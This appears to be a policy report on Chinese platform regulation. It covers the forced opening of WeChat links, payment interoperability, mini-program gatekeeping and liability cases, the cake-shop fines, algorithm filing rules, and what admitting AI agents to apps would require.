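| Group chat | Copy into a browser | Still closed | Shopping links on trial |
| Moments (WeChat's social feed) | Copy into a browser | Still closed | Not in the announcement |

On 17 September WeChat still failed MIIT's test because it showed users a warning page, which counted as an extra step. It had also opened only private chats to outside links, leaving out the places where links spread fastest. Pinduoduo, a shopping app in which Tencent has a stake, built its early business on WeChat users sharing group-buying offers with one another.

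MIIT may have sped up the second phase. On 24 November it suspended Tencent from updating its apps or releasing new ones, as Ropes & Gray's *Increased Government Oversight* (2022) notes, and the new link policy followed five days later. But the suspension concerned privacy law, and no official seems to have tied it to links. If the suspension did matter, MIIT got results through its power to stop Tencent from releasing software, which hurts any app company within weeks.

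Search opened up much less. In October 2021, articles from WeChat's public accounts briefly appeared in Google and Bing results, which Tencent blamed on a technical flaw that it then fixed. The next month, the government was considering whether to ask Tencent, ByteDance and others to let rivals show their content in search results, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tencent opens WeChat further to rivals* (2021). No such order seems to have followed.

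WeChat could also block links it had previously allowed. In January 2023 Douyin links stopped working in WeChat for about a day, while Taobao links still opened. According to TechNode's *WeChat temporarily blocks external links to Douyin* (2023), a spokesperson told the news service Yicai that WeChat strictly managed outside links to protect users' experience and data, and cracked down on special codes that baited or harassed users. Three months later, after years of fighting in court, Douyin and Tencent settled part of their dispute with a deal to promote videos together and let Douyin use material from Tencent Video.

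Four years after the deadline, Tencent, Douyin, Baidu and companies affiliated with Alibaba were still promising to open up. In October 2025 they signed an industry pact to promote interoperability, according to MLex's *China launches industry pact to address 'walled gardens' at online platforms* (2025).

### Did it change competition?

The order may have had little effect on competition, but the evidence is indirect. MIIT tested how links opened but set no target for how many people should click them, and Tencent included no traffic figures in its September statement. A careful study would compare Taobao's visits from WeChat before and after each phase, using data that Tencent and Alibaba hold.

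Alibaba kept losing ground to Pinduoduo and Douyin after links were opened, although it had seemed to have the most to gain. Perhaps shoppers were already used to opening the Taobao app directly. Douyin had also adapted to the blocking. Kelly Zhang, who ran ByteDance's China business, said the blocking had made users rely more on Douyin's own social features, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance claims WeChat banning links makes Douyin more social*. She was criticizing Tencent, but she may have been right. The order would probably have mattered more to a small company that couldn't build its own social network, but the public argument was almost entirely about three giants.

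The benefit to users is clearer, because they no longer had to copy a link into a browser to see what a friend had sent them.

### Why payment went further

Platforms also refused rivals' payment services. In 2021 Taobao and its sister site Tmall didn't take WeChat Pay, and shops on WeChat and JD.com didn't take Alipay. But the central bank had already rebuilt the underlying payment connections.

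Until 2018 payment companies such as Alipay and WeChat Pay connected directly to each bank. Only big companies could negotiate good terms with hundreds of banks, and the central bank couldn't clearly see the money moving between payment companies and banks. In August 2017 the central bank ordered payment companies to send online payments involving bank accounts through a new clearing house, NetsUnion, from 30 June 2018. NetsUnion's shareholders include bodies under the central bank and the payment companies of Tencent and Ant Group.

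When a customer pays with a bank card stored in WeChat, WeChat Pay now sends the instruction to the clearing house, which passes it to the customer's bank and works out what each side owes. Linking 100 payment companies directly to 200 banks would take 20,000 connections, but linking them all to a clearing house takes 300. A new payment company can reach every bank through one connection.

The next barrier was the QR codes that customers scan to pay in shops, because each payment company had its own. In 2019 the central bank called for common coding rules so that one company's app could read another's codes. In autumn 2021 Tencent and UnionPay, the national bank-card network, announced that customers could pay with UnionPay's app by scanning merchants' WeChat Pay codes. Many shops also display a payment processor's combined code, which works with both WeChat and Alipay.

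Three things helped open up payments. NetsUnion gave every company the same place to connect, so none of them had to ask a competitor for access. Common standards set out what a payment message or a code must contain. Payments are easy to standardise because they consist mainly of a payer, a payee and an amount. The central bank also licenses the payment companies and has held the money in their customers' accounts since 2019, so the companies had little room to invent reasons for delay. MIIT issues internet licences too, but in 2021 it had no common operator for links and no technical standard for a safe link.

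Even so, the clearing house connected payment companies to banks but did not require shops to accept a rival's payment service. People familiar with the talks said in July 2021 that Alibaba might bring WeChat Pay to Taobao and Tmall, according to Dow Jones' *China's Tencent Says It Will Make It Easier to Share Links*. Alibaba didn't announce the change until September 2024, days after SAMR declared the company's supervised rectification complete. By then Taobao was competing with Pinduoduo for shoppers in smaller cities, many of whom preferred WeChat Pay, so Alibaba also had a commercial reason to accept it.

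Taobao also gained customers from that change, and Tencent gained a fee on their payments. By contrast, when WeChat opens a Taobao link, Tencent loses some of its users' attention and earns nothing directly. This difference in incentives may explain as much as the central bank's powers do.

### Cash-gift links in 2026

WeChat's rules on induced sharing came up again before the Chinese New Year of 2026, when AI companies were giving away cash. Tencent's own assistant, Yuanbao, encouraged people to share links in WeChat chats to collect red envelopes. In early February, WeChat reportedly stopped those links from opening directly, then did the same to promotions for rival assistants, including Alibaba's Qwen.

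WeChat passed the first part of MIIT's 2021 test because it treated its owner's links like everyone else's. It failed the other two parts because users again had to take extra steps to open a link, unless preventing induced sharing counts as a proper reason. It may well count, since most people don't want family chats full of referral links and WeChat had announced the rule in 2021. But WeChat gave much the same reason for blocking Yidao, a competitor of Didi, in 2015. WeChat decides how many shared links are too many, because MIIT hasn't said publicly.

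Equal treatment also had unequal effects. Tencent could do without Yuanbao's links because it had other ways to reach WeChat users, and it later put Xiaowei inside WeChat itself. Alibaba has no such access. SAMR summoned seven platforms on 13 February over their promotions. *China market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions* (Cheng, 2026) lists the laws that officials told them to follow, which covered unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce. The list does not include the 2021 guidance on links.

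### What an order to admit agents would need

An agent needs much more access to an app than a link does. A link only has to open a page, and the user does the rest. An outside agent that orders dinner has to act under the user's account, read the delivery address, choose dishes, use a coupon and place the order. MIIT could write its 2021 test in three lines because the test covered only one action. For agents, MIIT would have to list the actions an app must allow, such as searching, ordering and cancelling, and decide which of them need the user's confirmation.

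Compliance would also be harder to check for agent access than for links, which an inspector can test in seconds by tapping them. An app could admit an agent and still make it useless by answering slowly, leaving out discounts or demanding a security check at every step. To detect this, officials would need to place real orders through test accounts and compare the agent's results with those of a person using the same app.

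The security exception would also matter more for agents than for links. A bad link can mislead a user, but a bad agent can spend the user's money, so an app has a better reason to refuse agents and can more easily hide a commercial motive for doing so. In December 2025 WeChat suspended some Doubao phone users' accounts, citing an "abnormal login environment", according to Xiong's *When AI Wants to Be Your New Portal*. That may have been an automatic fraud check or a way to stop a competitor, and an outsider can't tell which from the message. If the app alone decides which agents are unsafe, an order to admit them would probably be carried out as the order on links was, with a narrow first phase and conditions written by the company that has to open up.

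Under the payment model, an agent could instead pass one set of tests, get a licence and connect to many apps through a common standard. A regulator could suspend the agent, or an app that refused it without good cause. This system would take longer to build, and a central operator would see a lot of what people buy. It would also be harder to standardise than payment, because a hotel booking has far more parts than a money transfer.

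So far the industry has chosen pledges. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that the China Internet Association released a pact in July 2026 on how AI agents collect, process and use personal data. The 31 first signatories included Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcengine. Rules on data could remove one of the better reasons for refusing an agent, but not the commercial one. Zhou Hongyi, whose company Qihoo 360 lost to Tencent in 2014, points out that Taobao and Meituan earn money from users' attention, and that an agent which goes straight to the purchase skips the advertising. WeChat Pay could enter Taobao partly because Tencent and Alibaba both earned something from it. Regulators who order apps to admit agents might therefore also have to decide whether the apps can charge them, and how much, since an app could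 otherwise keep agents out by setting a high price.

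## Who decides which mini-programs get in, and who answers for them?

Tencent has decided which outside services to admit to WeChat since it launched mini-programs in 2017, so it has a long record of refusals and removals. It writes the entry rules, but Chinese law also requires it to keep some services out. When Tencent rejects a mini-program, it may be obeying the law, protecting its business, or both.

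### How a mini-program gets into WeChat

A developer registers an account under its legal identity and picks a category that describes its service. Some categories are open to anyone, and others require a licence or other document. A mini-program for sending parcels, for example, needs an express delivery licence, proof that the postal authority has registered the outlet, or a contract with a courier company, according to Tencent's *Small Program Open Service Categories*. Tencent usually checks such documents within one to seven days, according to its *Category introduction and configuration review*. Each mini-program can have up to five categories. The developer can apply for more if one of the five required a licence, at least 100 people a day have visited the mini-program over the past week, and it has broken no rules for three months.

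WeChat then reviews the code and every later update. Under Tencent's *WeChat Mini Program Platform Operation Specification*, it can reject a mini-program that hides its main function, doesn't match its description, or closely resembles an existing one. The published version must match the reviewed version, so a developer can't get a recipe collection approved and then publish a gambling program.

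Two of these rules protect Tencent as well as its users. Without Tencent's permission, a mini-program may not offer functions that duplicate or resemble WeChat's own. It also may not recommend, rank or collect links to other mini-programs and apps, and Tencent removes mini-programs that do. An outside AI agent that ran as a mini-program and chose shops for its users would probably break the second rule.

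Tencent increases penalties in steps, and can cut a mini-program off from sharing, search or payment before removing it. If a mini-game misleads players into opening other games, Tencent stops it from linking out for three days after a second offence and seven days after a third. After a fourth, Tencent blocks players from entering the game for 7, 15 or 30 days, or permanently. Tencent can also demand a deposit from sellers in risky trades and delay passing on their customers' payments. The automated penalty notice described in Tencent's developer documentation includes the reason, the offending content, a link to the rule and, for some penalties, a deadline for fixing the problem.

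Developers can appeal by correcting the problem and resubmitting, but Tencent hears the appeals itself. After repeated failures it can close the appeal channel, temporarily or permanently, and it can refuse service to other companies under the same control as the developer. A developer can still go to court, but judging by Douyin's lawsuits, that may take a long time.

### Feishu's wait for approval

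In early 2021 ByteDance complained that WeChat would not approve a mini-program for Feishu Docs, the document service in its office software, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance accuses Tencent of blocking its work-from-home tool Feishu on WeChat*. Xie Xin, a ByteDance vice-president, said the program had been in review for nearly two months and that Tencent would only say it was undergoing a security check. Finet, a Hong Kong financial news site, reported that WeChat had already banned two other Feishu mini-programs and that ByteDance had accused WeChat in February 2020 of blocking Feishu's web addresses. Finet expected the dispute to fade unless a third party intervened.

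As with the blocked links, Tencent had a commercial motive, since it sells competing office software, and a possible security reason, since shared documents can carry scams and banned content. If Tencent had refused under a named rule, ByteDance could have fixed the problem or contested the decision, but it could do neither while the review was unfinished.

Officials have since recognised delay as a form of exclusion. A compliance guideline from the market regulator in Guangdong, where Tencent has its headquarters, lists stalling a review or delisting a product without good reason as unfair competition. The guideline is not legally binding, but it draws on national rules that are. It puts the maximum fine at 3 million yuan, apparently under the law before its 2025 revision.

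### What the state requires of the platform

Four sets of rules add public duties to Tencent's private ones.

CAC's 2022 revision of its mobile app rules, which took effect that August, covers app distributors and names mini-program platforms alongside app stores. A distributor must register with the provincial internet regulator within 30 days of starting up. It must verify developers' identities, review each app before listing or updating it, and reject any whose name, icon or description contains illegal content or doesn't match the registered developer. If an app later breaks the law, the distributor must issue a warning, suspend the app or remove it, keep a record and report the matter. The law therefore requires much of WeChat's review, whether or not Tencent has its own reasons to do it.

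**MIIT's filing.** In July 2023 MIIT ordered the operators of apps, including mini-programs, to file with the telecoms authorities. This is separate from the filing of recommendation algorithms with CAC, which concerns how a service ranks and suggests things. MIIT made the platforms do the first check. Tencent's *Frequently Asked Questions* on filing describes the steps:

1. WeChat screens the mini-program's name for words that need official approval, such as "finance", "medicine" or "news".
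2. The developer submits identity documents, and the person who manages the mini-program scans their face.
3. WeChat checks the application within one or two working days.
4. MIIT texts a code to the applicant, who must confirm it within 24 hours or start again.
5. The provincial telecoms authority decides within 1 to 20 working days.

Filing opened for new mini-programs on 4 September 2023, and existing ones had until 31 March 2024 to file. WeChat now blocks unfiled new mini-programs from being published. An individual can file up to five mini-programs and a company up to 50. The filings gave the state a register that ties every mini-program to a named person, and Tencent did much of the work to build it.

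The E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, requires a platform to verify its merchants' identities, addresses and licences, keep those records up to date, and pass identity information to the market regulator and tax authorities. A platform that knows or should know that a merchant is selling unsafe goods or otherwise harming consumers, and does nothing, shares the merchant's liability. For goods that affect health, it can also be liable for failing to check a licence. The platform's rules for joining and leaving must be public and fair.

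Under the Guangdong guideline, a social network has the duties of a trading platform if it gives merchants a place to sell, displays their products, generates orders and takes payment. Officials look at what a company does, so WeChat's description of itself as a tool for connecting people and services doesn't exempt it. An AI agent that shows products, places orders and starts payment might meet the same test.

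Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to companies that run important platforms with a huge number of users and complex types of business. WeChat fits this description on any reasonable reading. Such a company must set up a compliance system and an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders. It must also write fair and open rules on how businesses on the platform handle personal data, stop serving businesses that seriously break data law, and publish regular reports on its own data protection. For serious violations of the law, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

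Article 58 requires Tencent to inspect how mini-program operators on its platform handle data, but courts still hold the operators responsible too. In May 2025 an internet court ruled against the operator of a WeChat mini-program over its collection of a customer's in-store purchase records through a QR code, according to MLex's *Chinese local court orders Tencent mini program apology over data collection* (2025).

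### The Daodou case

A copyright dispute was the first case in which Chinese courts had to decide whether Tencent is responsible for a mini-program's content. Hangzhou Daodou held the exclusive online rights to a series of psychology lessons. It found copies in three mini-programs run by Changsha Baizan, sued both Baizan and Tencent, and wanted Tencent to take the mini-programs down.

Under China's existing notice-and-takedown procedure, a rights holder notifies the service that carries pirated content, and the service must remove it or share liability for the further harm. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 27 February 2019 that this procedure did not fit mini-programs. *Application of the "Notice and Takedown Rule"* (Wang, 2022) recounts that the disputed lessons were on Baizan's server, and WeChat only carried data between that server and the user. Tencent couldn't delete a single lesson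 from the server. It could only cut the connection, which would remove the whole mini-program, including its lawful content. The judges compared Tencent to an internet access provider, which has no duty to take down particular content.

They did give Tencent other duties. It had to verify and publish developers' real names, so that rights holders would know whom to sue. It had to look for and stop obviously illegal material, such as pornography, gambling and terrorist content. It also had to run reasonable systems for protecting intellectual property.

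The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the result for different reasons. It rejected the comparison with an access provider and applied the Tort Law's general rule on online wrongs, under which a service that receives a valid notice must take "necessary measures". It found Tencent not liable because Tencent hadn't known of the copying and Daodou had sent it no notice. (Wang says Daodou did complain to Tencent, as does Yiu in *ISP Liability in China*, a law-firm note on the first ruling, so the accounts conflict.) Baizan had already removed the mini-programs, and the judges thought that deleting them entirely would have been disproportionate to the harm. But they also held that a platform that can't delete a single lesson must still act after a valid notice, and that its response should be technically possible and proportionate.

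The appeal ruling is more useful because it allows responses between removing everything and doing nothing. The Civil Code, which replaced the Tort Law in 2021, similarly requires a service to forward the notice to the accused user and take measures that suit the evidence and the type of service.

The first ruling also understated how much Tencent can see. As Wang notes, developers have to build mini-programs in Tencent's own framework and submit every update to it, which internet access providers don't require of websites. WeChat's automatic mode, in which its AI reads the source code, further weakens the comparison with access providers. A company whose agent has just read a mini-program will find it harder to argue that it can't know what the mini-program contains.

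Courts have since expected more of platforms that store content themselves. In 2025 the video app Kuaishou lost appeals over clips of two shows that its users had repeatedly posted, with damages of 60 million and 29.1 million yuan. According to the National Law Review, the judges denied it the usual protection from liability because it was large and sophisticated and had received several takedown requests. Those requests came from Tencent, which had argued in its own defense in Hangzhou that it could do little about other people's content. The cases differ because Kuaishou could delete individual clips. But in a 2025 report on WeChat's brand protection system, Tencent says that it too now goes beyond "reactive" notice and takedown.

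### Fines over fake cake shops

The largest penalties for merchants' conduct followed a complaint in July 2025 from a customer in Beijing, whose birthday cake had arrived with fresh flowers stuck into it. The shop claimed 378 branches, sold more than ten thousand cakes a month and displayed food licences. Inspectors visited more than 20 of its Beijing addresses and found no shops, and the licence numbers were all forged, according to Xinhua's *A Cake Order That Led to a Massive Fine* (2026). SAMR took over the case and assembled more than 200 officers from around the country.

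Investigators found 67,604 fake shops on seven platforms. The shops took orders and passed them to intermediaries, which gave each job to whichever real kitchen bid lowest. About 3.6 million cake orders were handled this way, according to Caixin's *Sweeping Probe Exposes China's 'Ghost Takeout' Scam* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *7 Platforms Fined Nearly 3.6 Billion Yuan* (2026) reports that the platforms had failed to check licences and had signed agreements with the intermediaries when they knew or should have known that the practice harmed customers.

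On 17 April 2026 SAMR imposed fines and confiscations of 3.597 billion yuan on seven food platforms. Pinduoduo's share was 1.522 billion, Meituan's 746 million, and the three Alibaba platforms' 630 million. JD.com and Douyin made up the rest. SAMR also fined the companies' legal representatives and food safety directors 19.69 million yuan in total, and barred the platforms from adding cake and dessert shops for three to nine months (Cheng 2026, *Seven food platforms penalized 3.6b yuan*).

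Regulators fined the platforms under the E-Commerce Law and the Food Safety Law. The E-Commerce Law caps the fine for failing to check merchants at 2 million yuan, so nearly all the money must have come under the Food Safety Law. Pinduoduo had 9,463 of the fake shops and paid about 161,000 yuan per shop, while the other six platforms paid about 36,000 per shop on average. The gap may reflect Pinduoduo's behaviour during the investigation. Caixin reports that the company withheld materials and gave investigators false information, and that one of its employees swallowed a note during questioning.

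SAMR has used the E-Commerce Law for smaller cases. In December 2025 it took 26.69 million yuan from Kuaishou's shopping business for a long list of failings, including poor handling of intellectual property complaints and providing services for illegal wildlife sales, according to CMS. Global Times reported that Beijing's regulator criticised Pinduoduo in June 2026 for rules that freed it from all liability in product disputes.

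### A control point and an excuse

The case for making the gatekeeper responsible is mostly practical. WeChat already had 4.3 million mini-programs in 2021, by Wang's figures. No agency could inspect them all, but officials can instruct the company that hosts them.

Platforms can remove mini-programs quickly, as they did with those offering ChatGPT in February 2023. Dozens had begun to offer access to the chatbot, which was not officially available in China. Regulators told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer it, directly or through third parties, according to a Nikkei report cited in Tech Wire Asia's *China denies local tech giants the right to offer ChatGPT-like services* (2023). By that Friday, a WeChat search for "ChatGPT" found no mini-programs, as Deng reported in the South China Morning Post. The cake case also shows the benefit of a single control point, since all seven platforms removed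 the unverified shops once SAMR began investigating.

But the cake case is also the best evidence that gatekeepers don't check carefully on their own. For years, the platforms had a legal duty to verify licences, yet tens of thousands of forged ones got past them. They earned commission from every fake shop. One customer's complaint to a district office started the investigation.

The evidence of wrongful exclusion is thinner, partly because refusals happen in private and the company that refuses holds the records. Feishu is a strong example, but the evidence comes largely from ByteDance. The ChatGPT removals show how little a developer may learn about the reason for a removal. *Chinese apps remove ChatGPT as global AI race heats up* (CNN, 2023) reports that one mini-program displayed a message that its content fell outside "the scope of the platform's open service", while two others cited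 a "violation of relevant laws and regulations" without naming any. If Nikkei was right, Tencent was following orders. But China's big tech companies were racing to build their own chatbots at the time, and a developer couldn't have told from those messages whether Tencent was obeying an order or removing competition.

The two kinds of mistake also carry very different penalties. Admitting fake shops cost Pinduoduo 1.5 billion yuan. Stalling a legitimate service without good reason risks a fine of only a few million yuan, unless SAMR takes on the work of proving abuse of dominance. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise platforms to refuse doubtful cases. But in practice, platforms seem to have been lax with merchants that paid them and strict with competitors, though a handful of cases can't establish a general pattern.

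The state can also be too cautious. The freeze on new cake shops kept out honest bakers as well as fake ones, and it protected the shops already on the platforms from new competition.

### Admitting services to an agent

An AI agent adds another stage of selection. A restaurant has to satisfy Meituan to be listed there, and Meituan has to satisfy WeChat to run a mini-program. WeChat's assistant then decides whether to suggest Meituan. Meituan currently has the duty to check the restaurant's food licence. If regulators extended that duty to the agent's operator, the operator would have a reason to use only large, well-documented sellers, and small shops would lose out. If they didn't, an agent could send customers to a fake cake shop and its operator could blame the platform that listed the shop. Who would compensate the customer is a separate question from who checks the licence.

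Regulators could reduce this problem by doing part of the checking themselves. A search of government records would have exposed the forged licence numbers in Beijing. In administrative guidance on online food sales, Guangzhou's market regulator already tells food platforms to check that a restaurant has a real shop at the address on its licence. If an agent's operator had to check each seller against an official register, and could rely on the result, it would have less need to judge for itself which sellers are safe and a weaker excuse for leaving out a seller that had passed.

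Disputes over commercial motives would remain. For those, regulators would need the operator to give its decision and a reason by a fixed date whenever it refuses a service, and to keep records that officials can inspect. WeChat's penalty notices already contain most of this for mini-programs it punishes. But a seller that an agent never picks would get no notice, so those cases would still depend on the operator's internal records.

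## What did algorithm filing and the rules on recommendation achieve?

Since March 2022, platforms in China have had to tell CAC about the algorithms that decide what their users see. CAC issued this rule, the Provisions on algorithmic recommendation, with MIIT, SAMR and the police ministry. The Provisions also ban unfair price differences between customers, and require platforms to let users turn off personalisation and to protect workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns.

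The CAC now has a list of algorithms behind the country's big apps, but the part it publishes reveals little about how any of them works. The clearest changes have come in food delivery, where the biggest platforms stopped docking riders' pay for lateness. Those changes seem to have resulted more from direct pressure by officials and the state trade union than from the platforms' filings.

### Who has to file, and what

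Article 2 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster) lists five types of algorithm. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Generating or synthesising content | A chatbot writes a reply |
| Personalised pushing | Douyin picks the next video |
| Ranking and selection | Weibo, a social network, compiles its list of hot searches |
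| Search and filtering | WeChat answers a search for coffee |
| Dispatch and decision-making | Meituan assigns an order to a rider |

Only services with "public opinion properties" or the capability for "social mobilisation" have to file. The Provisions define neither phrase. Both suggest that officials mainly had news and social media in mind, but map apps have filed too. A Guangzhou city guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, tells companies that anyone using recommendation algorithms to serve users in China must file. That is wider than the article the guide relies on, but a cautious company would still file.

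A company must file within ten working days of starting the service, so it can launch first and file later. CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to accept the filing and publish a number, or to refuse it and explain why. The only ground for refusal in the Provisions is incomplete documents. The company must show its number in the app, update the filing within ten working days of a change, and cancel it within 20 working days of closing the service.

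The Guangzhou guide lists four documents: a signed commitment, an account of how the company manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and the text the company proposes to publish, which is the only one the public sees.

*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), by Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes what CAC collects, based on the filing system's user manual and its screenshots. Companies had to name every dataset they had used to train the algorithm, including open-source ones, give the source of each, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal data. They also had to upload a self-assessment, and other pages had titles such as "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism". The manual did not require source code, although some observers had assumed that the government was getting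 it.

### Gaode's entry, field by field

Gaode, Alibaba's map app, publishes an explanation of its filed algorithms for users. Its entry for personalised recommendations has six fields.

| Field | What Gaode wrote, in summary |
| --- | --- |
| Name | Gaode personalised push algorithm |
| Filing number | 110114919700102220017 |
| Basic principle | Combine device data, logs and other data the user has authorised, infer the preferences of groups of people, then choose and rank content for those groups |
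| Operating mechanism | Match content to the preferences, adjust it as the user acts, and mix in different kinds of content |
| Where it applies | Pages that show places on the map, including the "nearby" page and the hotel and food channels |
| Purpose | Show users places on the map |

The filing number also seems to contain information. Its first six digits are the code of a Beijing district. The seventh digit from the end seems to give the type of algorithm. It is 2 here and in other personalised-push filings from 2022, including those by NetEase and Youku, and 4 for search algorithms. This matches Article 2, which lists personalised push second and search fourth among its five types. The next two digits, 22, appear to be the year.

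From the principle and mechanism fields in Gaode's entry, a hotel owner in Guangzhou can learn that Gaode guesses preferences for groups of users and that what a user taps changes what the app shows next. The purpose field is so general that it would fit any map app. The owner can't learn from the entry whether distance counts for more than reviews, or whether hotels that pay Gaode rank higher.

Some entries contain a little more detail. The page for Youku, Alibaba's video site, lists gender, age and region among the data the site uses and describes two techniques for finding videos that match a search, one based on keywords and one on a neural network. Sheehan and Du report that Weibo gave a formula for its hot-search list. It adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du thought an outsider could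 have guessed this.

When the CAC published the first entries, the BBC reported that Chinese internet companies had shared details of their algorithms with regulators for the first time. The newsletter Pekingnology, in *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, called the published descriptions less exciting than such headlines suggested. Both were partly right, because the regulators had received more information than they made public.

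### From 30 entries to hundreds of AI services

CAC's first list, published in August 2022, had 30 entries, including NetEase's news recommendations and Qihoo 360's search engine. Each entry gives the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, the main use and the filing number. CAC has added to the registry in batches since then, but it doesn't seem to publish a running total for recommendation algorithms.

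The government then extended filing to other kinds of AI. According to *汉坤专递* (2026), a newsletter by the law firm Han Kun, rules on synthetic content, such as cloned voices and swapped faces, took effect in January 2023 and require both service providers and their technology suppliers to file. CAC's first list of these filings, in June 2023, had 41 entries. Since August 2023, generative AI services open to the public that could influence opinion have also needed a security assessment and a filing. An app that only calls a model another company has filed goes through a lighter procedure, called registration, with the local CAC office.

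The CAC had accepted filings from 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. By 1 November 2025 the total was 611, and 306 apps had registered, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. In September and October 2025, 73 services filed and 35 apps registered.

Specialists disagree about whether this procedure amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two views. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many AI companies now only have to register their security assessments with local offices and don't need a licence before launch. Sheehan thinks that regulators in practice came to treat registration more like licensing. The two descriptions could fit different companies, because a developer with its own chatbot has to prove far more than an app that uses another company's.

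Chinese legal scholars criticize the original algorithm filing on similar grounds. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, finds that lawyers disagree about the filing's legal nature, that nobody has clearly defined what a filing must contain, and that the disclosure system is inadequate. 刘 proposes treating a filing as the official record of a fact. On that view, a filing number would show users that CAC knows about an algorithm, not that CAC has approved it.

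Sheehan and Du also doubted whether CAC could use the information it received. They cited a report that ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their systems to officials at a meeting. They still thought the registry was worth having, because it could show CAC the gaps in its knowledge and prepare it to demand more. They compared it to China's early internet controls, which outsiders called futile but which eventually worked.

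### The switch

Article 17 requires a platform either to offer recommendations that don't target the individual or to give users a convenient way to turn off algorithmic recommendation. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags the platform has attached to them. The Personal Information Protection Law had already required a non-personalised option for marketing since November 2021.

Big companies quickly added switches for turning off algorithmic recommendations. *算法推荐终于可关闭*, a Chinese commentary from the time, called the rule a world first and noted that the major internet companies were already acting on it. But a switch can be hard to find. In Gaode, a user has to open "Mine", then "Settings", then "About Gaode Map", then "Privacy settings". Gaode tells users who can't find the button that they can contact customer service, which suggests that some users have trouble finding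 it.

Enforcement has been light. MIIT regularly publishes lists of apps that break data rules, and these have included apps that force users to accept targeted pushing. No published fine seems to rest on Article 17 itself. The Provisions allow fines of at most 100,000 yuan, and only when a company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. SAMR's 2021 fine on Alibaba was about 182,000 times that maximum.

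Platforms haven't published how many users turn personalisation off, so outsiders can't tell whether having the option changed much. Regulators evidently still consider it useful. According to Han Kun, rules on the online marketing of financial products, in force since 30 September 2026, require anyone who uses algorithms to sell loans, insurance or investments to offer the same choice.

### What opting out costs

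A field experiment at Alibaba gives the best idea of what users and sellers lose without personalisation. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2024), Tianshu Sun and colleagues simulated a strict data law by removing personal data from the algorithm that recommends products on Alibaba's shopping homepage. They did this for 555,800 randomly chosen customers and compared them with customers whose recommendations still used personal data. Because the groups were assigned at random, the removal of the data should explain the difference in behaviour.

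Customers without personalisation clicked on about three-quarters fewer of the products they were shown, browsed about a third less, and bought roughly four-fifths less from the recommendations. The algorithm also showed the same products to far more people. Small merchants with unusual goods lost the most, because they depend on the platform to find the few customers who want them.

These numbers probably overstate how much someone loses by using the switch. People who choose to opt out may care less about recommendations than the random customers in the experiment, who had no choice. Alibaba had also built its homepage around personal data, and if the change had been permanent, it could have designed a better one that didn't use that data. Some customers could still find what they wanted through search.

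Even so, a drop of that size gives a platform a strong reason to put the switch four menus deep. The loss to small merchants is also awkward for regulators, who want to stop big platforms from squeezing those merchants. If most people opted out, popular brands would gain.

How much an AI agent would need personal data would depend on the request. If a user asks for an iced coconut latte from the nearest Luckin, the agent needs little more than an address. A user who asks for "something nice for dinner" has specified almost as little as the shoppers on Alibaba's homepage, so an agent without personal data would probably suggest whatever is popular or ask more questions.

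### Different prices for different customers

When a platform uses its data to charge loyal customers more than new ones, people in China call it "killing the regulars." Article 21 of the Provisions forbids unreasonable differences in price or other terms based on consumers' preferences and buying habits. The Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban.

The best-known case came before algorithm filing or the recommendation rules took effect. A top-tier Ctrip member paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room, then found that the hotel's own price was about 1,378 yuan. In July 2021 a court in Shaoxing, in eastern China, ordered Ctrip to refund the difference and pay her three times that amount. The judges relied on consumer-fraud law, so she didn't have to show how Ctrip's algorithm had treated her.

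Proving discrimination by an algorithm is harder. If two people look up the same room for the same night and one sees 300 yuan while the other sees 330, the platform may have used the second customer's spending history to set the price. But the first customer may have a coupon, or the last cheap room may have sold between the two searches. An investigator would have to repeat the search while changing nothing except the customer's history, which only the platform can do reliably.

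Some price differences are also legitimate. Beijing's *科技法治典型案例集*, an official collection of model cases on technology and law, includes a passenger's suit against a ride-hailing platform over discounts for new users, and presents it as a test of when such discounts are justified. Most shops offer something to attract first-time customers, and banning such offers would raise prices for those customers without lowering them for anyone else.

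The newer rules are more specific. *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds* (Cheng, 2026) describes measures from SAMR and CAC that bar online trading platforms from using big data for discriminatory pricing. The measures took effect on 1 February 2026 and use much the same test as the Guangdong guideline to decide when a social network counts as a trading platform. Bird & Bird notes that pricing rules in force since April 2026 also require platforms to prominently display the rules behind dynamic prices. Customers who know that a fare rises with demand can at least check for likely causes of high demand, such as rain.

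So far the evidence of change is mainly promises. In May 2026 Qunar said it had set up a task force on price transparency and on price discrimination against repeat users, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). No regulator seems to have published a before-and-after comparison of prices, although officials could make one with test accounts.

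### The algorithm campaigns

From 24 November 2024 to 14 February 2025, CAC and the three other authorities behind the Provisions ran a campaign against common problems with platform algorithms. Platforms had until the end of December to inspect themselves, and officials then checked the results. The targets included feeds that keep showing people more of the same, manipulated hot-search lists, unfair prices, and delivery algorithms that put riders under excessive time pressure. The Provisions already banned much of this, so the campaign was in effect a second attempt to enforce them.

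In early 2025 Douyin opened a website about its recommendations that revealed more than a typical filing. For each video, Douyin estimates how likely the user is to take actions such as liking or sharing it. It multiplies each probability by a weight for the action's value and uses the result to set the video's priority.

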